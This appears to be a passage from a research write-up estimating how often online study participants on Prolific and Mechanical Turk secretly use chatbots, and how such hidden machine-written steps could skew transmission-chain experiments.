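If participants secretly use a chatbot, an experiment with "human" transmitters may contain more machine influence than its design suggests. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, estimates of the share of online participants who used models were often around a third. More recent evidence shows large differences between platforms.

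The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions to studies on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. ChatGPT had helped with only 1 per cent of the submissions, with no upward trend between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once, 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. In just over half of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied an answer about something personal, such as an attitude or preference. The true share of assisted submissions could be higher because most of the workers also used other AI services, or lower because the sample contained only regular ChatGPT users.

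Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found a much higher rate on another platform. In July and August 2025, they ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8 per cent of Prolific participants and 83.7 per cent of Mechanical Turk participants of using a model, based mainly on copying and pasting. The Prolific figure is only four people, and many of the Mechanical Turk answers came from closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated fraud.

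The suspected answers were more alike than the others, with an average embedding similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347. They also showed less support for strict rules on drone data, among other differences in opinion. However, Xu and Malkin could not tell whether these opinions came from a model or from careless participants clicking at random.

In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a detector classified all 456 comments from a Prolific sample as human-written. But in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), nine of 155 respondents to a survey about collecting human data admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

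Even a small share of machine-written steps can affect where a chain ends up. Suppose models rely on their own habits three times as much as people do, with the weights of 0.6 and 0.2 used earlier for learners A and B. If models secretly write 1 per cent of the steps, the weighting formula gives them about 3 per cent of the influence on the end point. If they write 8 per cent, it gives them about 21 per cent. An experiment on moral arguments could then underestimate how differently people and models behave, because some of its "human" steps would reflect a model's habits.

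Asking participants not to use AI may reduce its use. Xu and Malkin made this request of another 50 Prolific participants and found no suspected cases, although the drop from four to zero could be chance.
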